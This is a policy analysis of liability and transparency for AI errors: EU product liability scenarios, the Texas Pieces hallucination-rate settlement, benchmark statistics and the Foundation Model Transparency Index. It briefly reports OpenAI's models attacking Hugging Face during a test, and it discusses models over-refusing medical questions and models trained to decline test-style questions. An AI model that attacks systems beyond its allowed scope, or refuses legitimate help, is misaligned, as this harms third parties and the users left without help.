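Suppose a company launches an app in January 2027 that answers questions about prescription medicines. A patient asks how much of a liquid medicine to take, the app tells her 50 ml instead of 5 ml, and she spends a week in hospital. The directive clearly covers her injury. A tenfold error from an app sold for this purpose is strong evidence of a defect, and the company's main defence would be that the answer was only information. The company could also ask for a reduction in damages if the correct dose was printed on the bottle. If a nurse had relied on the app and given the overdose, the nurse's mistake would not reduce what the company owed the patient.

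The patient could also sue the developer of the model inside the app. The developer might reply that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions, since a component maker is not liable for such defects. Her case would be harder if she had asked a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer does not present the chatbot as a source of doses, although it can foresee questions about medicines.

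In the second case, an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant. The chatbot invents a fraud conviction, and the applicant loses a job paying €40,000 a year. The directive does not let him recover the salary or compensation for his damaged reputation. If the accusation caused medically certified depression, he could claim for treatment and for income lost through the illness. He would still have to persuade the court that a false accusation is a failure of safety. A court order like the one in Munich or a complaint under the GDPR would suit him better.

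The third victim invests €20,000 in a bond after a chatbot falsely tells her that the state guarantees it. The issuer collapses. Her loss is purely economic, so she has no claim under the directive, however obvious the chatbot's mistake was. She would have to rely on contract law, negligence or financial regulation. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit on liability for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for the money they lose. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its agent causes.

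### How each rule affects safety and who bears the loss

An example with invented figures shows how fault-based and strict liability differ. Suppose a chatbot gives one million answers, and 1 in 10,000 causes €500 of property damage. The expected damage is 100 × €500 = €50,000. A safeguard costing €20,000 would prevent half of this damage, or €25,000, so society gains €5,000 if the developer installs it.

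Whether the developer does so depends on what it expects to pay. The table assumes that, under the fault-based rule, a court would find the developer careless for omitting the safeguard and liable for all 100 accidents.

| Rule | Developer's cost without safeguard | Developer's cost with safeguard | Developer's choice | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, every victim recovers | €50,000 | €45,000 | Installs it | €0 |
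| Strict, one victim in ten recovers | €5,000 | €22,500 | Skips it | €45,000 |
| Fault-based, every entitled victim recovers | €50,000 | €20,000 | Installs it | €25,000 |
| Fault-based, one entitled victim in ten recovers | €5,000 | €20,000 | Skips it | €45,000 |

If every victim with a valid claim receives compensation, the developer installs the safeguard under both strict and fault-based liability. The rules differ in who bears the €25,000 of damage that still occurs. Under strict liability, the developer pays for it and can pass it on by charging customers 2.5 cents more per answer. The developer also has a reason to stop giving answers whose risks outweigh their value. Under fault-based liability, the developer owes nothing because it was careful, so 50 people lose €500 each unless they have their own insurance.

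If only one victim in ten recovers compensation, the safeguard reduces the developer's bill under strict liability from €5,000 to €2,500, so the developer saves money by skipping a worthwhile precaution. More than 80% of victims would have to recover for the safeguard to pay for itself. Under the fault-based rule the figure is only 40%, because a developer that installs the safeguard is not liable. Fault-based liability can therefore deter better in theory, but fewer victims are likely to recover under it because they have to prove carelessness, as Walters failed to do.

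The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions may therefore matter as much as strict liability itself, since they increase the share of victims who recover compensation. Abolishing the old law's €500 deduction for property damage also increases that share, because the deduction would have left every victim in this example with nothing. Few people will sue alone over €500 even now, but the directive allows representative actions, in which an organization sues on behalf of many consumers.

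### The case against strict liability

Opponents fear, as the Hangzhou court did, that strict liability will discourage innovation. A developer gains little when its model gives a correct free answer about a medicine, even if the answer greatly benefits the patient, but may have to pay the full cost of a wrong one. It may therefore make the model refuse more medical questions than is good for patients. This objection is strong because the methods for reducing hallucinations also suppress correct answers.

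One reply is that developers, unlike an injured patient, can spread the cost through their prices. The directive limits developers' exposure by excluding purely economic losses, which are probably the most common result of wrong answers. It also lets small software companies agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from them if their component is defective. Recital 3 predicts that clearer rules will encourage people to adopt AI, but it cites no evidence.

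A second objection is that users can often prevent harm by checking an answer, but may check less if they expect full compensation. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told MLex that the products' features depend on how people use them. The directive lets courts reduce the compensation of careless users. This works well for someone who ignored the label on a bottle, but less well for a user who had no practical way to check an answer.

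Defining a defect is a more serious difficulty. If a court treats one wrong dose as a malfunction, like one exploding bottle, the developer pays for every such error. The court could instead ask whether the model as a whole is as safe as the public can expect. Since no developer can promise a hallucination rate of zero, the court might decide that one harmful answer in 20,000 is acceptable. The developer in the numerical example would then owe nothing once it had installed the safeguard, and the victims would bear the remaining €25,000, as they would under the fault-based rule.

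Supporters of the directive can reply that courts have applied the same test to medical devices and cars for decades, and that legal standards become clearer through judgments. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts and the European Commission to collect them in a public database. One judgment might help many other victims, because a court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The directive does not specify whether the identical copies of a model that millions of people use count as a series.

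### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the losses that product liability leaves out. Claimants would still have needed to show fault, but the directive would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The proposal would have covered any loss recognised by national liability law, including companies' losses.

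The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The falsely accused applicant still has his right to sue under national law, but without the help the directive might have given him in proving his case. The directive would have helped the investor only if her country's law allowed claims for purely financial loss.

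The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, saying people would call the charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its maker liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Her argument does not fully answer theirs, since the act mainly regulates companies' conduct and does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

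Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover harm during development and testing. The Product Liability Directive covers such harm poorly, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked during a test in July, could not have used the directive in any case, because it is a company. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses another unresolved problem, how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

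### Insurance for AI errors

Liability does little for a victim if the company cannot pay, and many smaller companies will depend on insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers published eight days before the new law takes effect, warns that existing business policies may have gaps. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

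Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or defamation claims arising from generative AI. By contrast, in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected, including through hallucinations. Such a policy requires a reliable measure of how well the tool performed at the start, which is hard to obtain when hallucination rates vary so much between tests.

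Insurance can also weaken or preserve the incentive to take care. In the numerical example with full recovery, an insurer would expect to pay €50,000 without the safeguard and €25,000 with it. If the insurer can verify that the safeguard works, it can reduce the premium by up to €25,000, and the developer still has a reason to spend €20,000 on the safeguard. If the insurer cannot verify this, it has to charge the same premium with or without the safeguard, and the developer gains nothing from it. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can obtain product liability insurance.

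## The Texas settlement over a published hallucination rate

Insurers and hospitals want to know how often an AI tool makes mistakes, and some companies advertise a figure. A false figure can mislead buyers before any output harms anyone. On 18 September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that had advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. His office had investigated it under the state's consumer protection law, which allowed the office to act without having to show that a patient had been injured.

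### What Pieces advertised

Pieces sells software that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts summaries and clinical notes for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% (1 in 100,000).

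The state alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. It did not publish a rate of its own.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. In a statement printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and covers only how it reported hallucination rates. It said it had spent several years developing its own scale for classifying errors by severity because the industry had no common one. That may well be true, but it also means Pieces decided which errors counted as severe. Neither the attorney general's announcement nor the company's reply stated how many summaries anyone had checked.

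Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* cites a study in which two general-purpose models summarized 50 detailed medical notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o put incorrect information in 21 of its 50 summaries, or 42%. This does not prove that Pieces' figure of 0.001% was false, since the study tested other software and counted errors of any severity. One of the organizations behind the study, Mendel, also works on detecting hallucinations in AI output. But the two rates are so far apart that a hospital would need to know exactly what Pieces meant by "severe".

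### What Pieces agreed to

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a Texas district court must approve under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58* (Texas Public Law). Pieces admitted nothing and paid nothing, although the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one year on request.

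Whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its software's accuracy, it must either define the measure and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, as WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains. A hospital may learn less from the second option, because an auditor could confirm the number without anyone telling the hospital which errors count as severe.

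Pieces must also give its customers documentation. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, list the contents, which include:

- the data and models used to train the software
- its intended purpose, and any training staff need to use it properly
- known or reasonably knowable risks, such as physical injury from an inaccurate output
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely
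- whatever else users need to understand outputs and "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy"

The agreement sets no maximum error rate. Pieces could go on advertising a rate of 1 in 100,000 if it had the evidence. Singer and colleagues, lawyers at Kelley Drye, think the terms indicate what state enforcers may expect of any generative AI company. They also suggest that customers use the list to question their own suppliers. The terms bind only Pieces, however, and no court ruled on whether the advertised rate was false.

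### What a hallucination rate must specify

A hallucination rate is the number of errors found divided by the number of outputs checked, so it depends on what counts as one output. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe errors. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 statements instead, and each summary contained 20 statements, there would be 1,080 severe errors.

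The choice of prompts can matter even more. In 2025 OpenAI published hallucination rates of roughly 1% to 4% for its GPT-5-thinking model on three sets of prompts, with web search switched off. Fan and colleagues measured 64.8% for the same model on HalluHard, also without search. HalluHard is much harder because its questions cover niche material and the model must cite sources. A company that could choose between these tests could advertise a much lower rate.

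A published hallucination rate also needs a definition of error. HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source is wrong or does not support the claim. When GPT-5.2-thinking answered research questions with web search, 6.4% of its claims had a faulty reference, but 51.6% had content the source did not support. Checking only whether the references exist would have missed most of these errors. In a hospital, the definition also has to cover omissions, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient even if every statement in it is true.

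A person or an automated checker then has to grade the outputs. Fan and colleagues compared their automated checker with an older one, SAFE, which reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns. SAFE agreed with human graders on whether sources supported claims in 81.8% of cases, and the newer checker agreed in 87.9%. Replacing the checker can therefore change a model's hallucination rate even if its answers stay the same.

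To identify severe errors, the graders also need a scale, preferably with examples, that separates a misspelled street name from a tenfold overdose, so that two doctors would usually put the same error in the same class. Finally, the rate needs a rule for refusals, because a model that declines to answer makes no false statement but does not help anyone.

### How many outputs someone has to check

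Suppose the true rate of severe errors is p, and doctors check n randomly chosen summaries. The probability that they find no severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the doctors find no severe error in n summaries, they can be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

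| Summaries checked, with no severe error | Upper bound on the rate | Severe errors this would allow in 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 162,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,620 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 54 |

To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, doctors thus need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they find one, they need to check about 474,000 in total. Pieces had produced more than enough summaries to draw such a sample, but a summary counts only if someone has compared it with the patient's record. A lack of complaints is weak evidence because busy staff may not notice an error.

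At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Software could do a first pass. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the summaries, doctors would have to review 3,000 false alarms, which is feasible. Missed errors are a bigger problem, because software that catches only half of the severe errors doubles the necessary sample to 600,000. The company can learn what share the software catches only by testing it on known errors.

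The formula also assumes that the sample resembles the summaries hospitals will receive. A new version of the model, or a hospital with different records, weakens that assumption. A more modest claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would require much less checking, about 250 hours for 3,000 clean summaries.

Higher rates can be measured with smaller samples, but sample size still matters. OpenAI's two figures for GPT-6 Astra are 4.2% and 2%, and two independent runs would each need roughly 500 questions before a gap like that was unlikely to be chance.

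### Enforcement against other accuracy claims

This arithmetic makes enforcement easier. A regulator may find it very expensive to prove that a company's true error rate is above 1 in 100,000, but it can ask how many outputs the company checked. The agreement with Pieces forbids unsubstantiated accuracy claims as well as false ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, likewise expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it.

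A week after the Texas announcement, the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold an AI service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had designed the model to classify academic writing only, so the 98% figure was misleading largely because customers used the tool on other material. The final order, in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case was not about hallucinations, since the tool classifies text rather than writing it, but a hallucination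 rate measured on unusually simple patient records could mislead a hospital in the same way.

These cases deal with what a company chooses to advertise. A company can avoid them by publishing no error rate, which is one argument for requiring companies to publish one.

### What current tests find

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without searching the web. The original version, presented in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. The current version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

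Artificial Analysis publishes three results for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals ignored. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only in part.

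Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, 8%, which means it declined or only partly answered the other 92% of the questions it could not get right. A very low hallucination rate therefore doesn't indicate high accuracy.

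The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models, one cautious and one with very little knowledge. The last two columns show scores after subtracting one point and three points, respectively, for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
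| Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% | 67 | 43 |
| Cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 4% | 48 | 44 |
| Model that knows little | 10 | 7 | 83 | 8% | 41% | 3 | −11 |

Fable 5.2 scores highest by a wide margin if a wrong answer loses one point, but the cautious model scores slightly higher if it loses three. The right penalty depends on the use. Someone preparing a pub quiz would probably prefer Fable 5.2, while a nurse looking up a dose might prefer the cautious model. The third model has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, although 41% of its definite answers are wrong.

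Penalties have also changed the ranking of real models. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic led on the net score because its models hallucinated less.

Web search can also reverse a ranking. HalluHard starts from 950 questions, and a second model writes two follow-up questions for each conversation. These are its rates for two leading models of late 2025:

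| Hallucination rate on HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average without search | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Average with search | 38.2% | 30.2% |
| Medical guidelines, with search | 48.8% | 29.2% |
| Coding, with search | 15.8% | 29.0% |

OpenAI's model hallucinated less than Anthropic's without search but more with it. Search did not always help, and on legal questions it slightly raised GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

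Newer models do not always score better. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a reference world whose facts the testers control. On its hardest settings, OpenAI's older o3 had a hallucination rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gaps are small, and the testers selected these settings because several models did badly on them, so the result shows little more than a tie. On most of HalluHard, newer and larger models in the same family did clearly better.

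Google DeepMind has tested consistency instead. Its Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best result of 92.4%. The standard is demanding because a model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time still has about a 10% chance of at least one mistake in 100 attempts. A hospital that orders thousands of summaries a day needs this consistency more than someone who asks a chatbot one question.

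### Whether a required standard rate would help users

A law could require every developer to publish its hallucination rate on one standard test. Companies could no longer choose the most flattering test, and customers could compare models directly. The requirement might also give developers a stronger reason to reduce errors. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, the hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the total score and accuracy on the same questions makes up 10%, according to Raschka.

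One objection is that developers would tune their models to the test, and might even design a test that suits them. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that a Google model scored highest on an accuracy test Google had created, although Google kept some questions private and accepted models from other companies.

Private questions help against memorization. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers have trained on the public ones. But a developer could also teach a model to decline short factual questions like those in the test. This would improve the rate on both public and private questions without making the model more reliable in long conversations, and a legal requirement would give developers more reason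 to do it. An independent tester could change the format regularly, but rates from different years would then be harder to compare. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes one possible candidate for an independent test, a public one that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact is building and that outsiders can audit.

The variation between uses is harder to overcome. Of the two models in the HalluHard table, Opus 4.5 had the lower average rate with search, so a programmer who relied on that average would pick it, even though it hallucinated almost twice as often as the other model on coding. Publishing a separate rate for each field would solve part of the problem, but a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to cover them all. The rate would also have to appear alongside accuracy, or the law would favor models that refuse to answer.

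Even an accurately measured hallucination rate would do little for an individual user. Someone who learns that a chatbot is wrong 4% of the time still does not know which answers are wrong, and has to check anything important just as they would at 10%. They might even check less if the official rate is low. Publishing the rate would mainly help companies that buy AI tools in large quantities, since they can use it to compare suppliers and decide how much checking to pay for.

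A single compulsory rate for all foundation models therefore seems not to be worth the burden. Two narrower rules seem better. The first would extend the Pieces terms to every company that advertises a hallucination rate, requiring it to publish its definition of an error, its method and the number of outputs it checked. Companies that do not advertise a rate would not have to publish anything, which limits the burden of the rule but lets them stay silent.

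The second would require a standard test for particular high-risk tasks, such as summarizing hospital records. This task varies little between hospitals, and doctors could agree on what counts as a severe error, including omissions. A common severity scale would also address Pieces' complaint that none existed. Each hospital could then repeat the test on 3,000 of its own summaries. If it found no severe errors, it could be reasonably confident that the rate of such errors for its patients was below 1 in 1,000.

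## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Pieces had to explain its hallucination rate only because it had advertised one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index records how much large developers disclose when the law requires little disclosure. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023, partly so that consumers could understand models' limitations or seek redress for harm, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

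The index gives each company a score out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 in December 2025.

### How the researchers score companies

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover how the model is made, including its training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its test results and release, and 36 cover its use and oversight afterwards. The researchers specify what earns each point. For example, a company must state the size of its training data to at least one significant digit.

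In 2023 the researchers looked for the answers in public documents. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports for publication, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise. For the 2025 edition they contacted 23 companies, but only seven (30%) submitted reports, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six more companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

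Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and could correct the researchers or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The team also had an AI agent search the websites of the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. A small deployer or the victim of a false output would probably miss more published information than these specialists did.

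### Why the average fell

Most of the 17-point fall comes from changes in which companies were scored, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only about 6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22 and account for another 8 or 9 points. The rest occurred because the companies that dropped out had scored above average in 2024.

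Even the nine companies' scores are not strictly comparable. The researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, some of them stricter. A developer could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Part of this gap may exist because less forthcoming companies are less likely to take part, but only a company can reveal what it has never published. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the average fell by less than 2 points, because large gains at IBM (64 to 95) and Writer (56 to 72) nearly offset losses at other companies.

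Some individual declines are clear. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35, named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. It lost every point on how it builds its models, but the researchers had also switched from assessing a downloadable model to assessing a closed one, and had to find the answers themselves.

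The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. The latest scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey, repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025.

### What companies disclose and withhold

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs follow with 72 and 66, then Anthropic with 46, while xAI and Midjourney share last place with 14. The leaders mostly sell to other businesses, and the four companies that do so averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in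 responsible AI* describes transparency as a selling point of IBM's Granite models. Users of free chatbots have much less power than business customers to demand documentation.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on usage, 26% on computing power and 29% on their models' impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

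Estimating how many people a model's hallucinations might reach requires knowing both its error rate and its number of outputs. No company in the index gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model.

### Accuracy, risk and harm after release

None of the 100 indicators specifically asks for a hallucination rate. The table gives results for the most relevant indicators on testing and risk.

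| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
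| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

Almost every company published capability scores, but none disclosed enough for readers to rule out that its model had memorized the test answers during training.

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores attract customers, whereas published risks could bring lawsuits. Published risk results could help a claimant show what a developer knew and which precautions it had considered, evidence that Walters lacked. Stronger liability could therefore make voluntary disclosure rarer, which is a reason to make some disclosure compulsory.

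Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Google is not among them, although Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, count its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of that spring. This is probably because Google published its documents late, and the yes-or-no indicator gives no credit for results published after release. IBM, the only company whose risk tests outsiders could repeat, gave scores for categories such as violence, deception and leaks of personal data, but not for invented facts.

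Seven indicators cover monitoring after release, and companies earned 43% of those points on average. IBM earned all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The indicators cover topics such as rewards for finding flaws, protection from legal action for honest researchers, and disclosure of security incidents and misuse. A patient following a wrong dose from a chatbot is neither a security incident nor misuse, so a company could probably earn all seven points without reporting any such case. The closest indicator requires a summary of the main kinds of user feedback, which might include complaints about false answers.

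### Whether the index could serve as a basis for law

A legislature could make the disclosures covered by the 100 indicators compulsory. This would stop companies from declining to take part, but the index only counts whether a company has given an answer, so the law would also have to require that the answer be true.

IBM stated that it had trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running continuously, 768 chips would reach that total in about 45 days. Interruptions might explain the gap, but Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* awards the points without mentioning it in the reasons given. The report also lists a later version, Granite 3.3, as the model scored. A regulator would need the power to ask IBM about both discrepancies and to inspect its records.

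Some points also require very little information. IBM earned three by stating that it had acquired no new training data from human workers, because this also answered the questions about the workers' instructions and treatment. A company that does use such workers can earn the last of those points by saying it does not know how they are treated. IBM also received a point for the question about what it pays for licensed data, although it said one contract prohibited disclosure. These rules are reasonable in a voluntary survey, where they encourage companies to explain what they cannot answer. In a statute, the rule on contracts would be a loophole, since developers could write secrecy clauses into their agreements.

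The total score is also a problem because it counts water consumption as much as a risk evaluation. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risk and Writer 40%. A hospital choosing a supplier by total score could pick the one that discloses less about risk.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, would begin by asking who will use the information and for which decision. By that standard, a single list of 100 questions doesn't serve different users especially well, because a planning authority may need figures for water and energy, while a clinic buying a chatbot needs error rates for medical questions.

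Expert grading can detect weaknesses that a checklist misses. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers found that companies were publishing more about risk but that their evaluations were narrow and had weak validity. They also said the outside evaluators were not truly independent, so a company that names its evaluators may not have had independent scrutiny. But experts can disagree, and a company could more easily challenge a regulator's fine based on their judgment than one for leaving a question blank.

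Wan and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that earlier editions rewarded disclosures that were not useful, and they tightened the rules for that reason. They also now count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts, so that outsiders can check the result. This works well for test scores but does not help with claims about training data or incidents, which usually only the company can verify.

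The researchers also see the index as a way to change companies' behavior, and cite the performance of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence. Some of that improvement may reflect skill at completing the form, since almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' examples. The researchers disclose that the Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these ties did not affect the scores. They also publish each company's answers alongside their reasons for the scores, which lets outsiders check for favoritism.

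### What the researchers recommend

The researchers want governments to focus on the subjects that companies have been least open about: training data, computing power, usage and effects on society. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these, but they expect training data scores to rise once companies comply with a European Union rule requiring public summaries of that data. Usage and effects on society are the most relevant of the four subjects to hallucination.

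*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which shares an author with the index, deals more directly with harm after release. Longpre and Appel say that many outside researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected developers. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, rewards for finding flaws, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected. A researcher who found three chatbots inventing convictions for the same person could then notify all three developers at once.

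A dated report would also help the victim prove that a developer had received notice, but it would not settle which employees knew, the question Starbuck still faces. Longpre and Appel designed their system mainly for researchers, so people who find false statements about themselves would need access to it too.

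## Disclosure laws in the European Union, California and New York

The Foundation Model Transparency Index depends on companies' cooperation, and most of the companies its researchers contacted in 2025 sent no report. The European Union and California now require some disclosures, and New York will from 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to publish a hallucination rate. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because regulators and business customers can use it to get information about a model's limitations. The two state laws deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk.

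### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Under guidelines from the European Commission, a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, distinguishes three audiences:

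- Regulators can request technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, including the test results.
- Businesses that build the model into their own systems must receive enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.
- The public gets a summary of the training content, which the developer writes on an official template.

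According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the public summary mainly helps copyright holders assess what kinds of content a developer used. The summary does not cover accuracy.

Business customers are entitled to more information. *Annex XII* of the European Union's AI Act sets out the minimum they must receive, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and the origin of its training data, but not an error rate. A firm building a medical app might also ask how often the model invents doses. Article 53 requires the developer to provide a good understanding of the model's limitations as well as the listed items, so the firm would have the better argument if the developer replied that it had already supplied everything on the list. If the developer still refused, the firm could use a European Commission complaints channel for downstream providers (2026).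 A lawyer who only uses a chatbot to draft documents has no such right to information.

Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but the rule does not require a warning that the answers may be wrong.

#### Models with systemic risk

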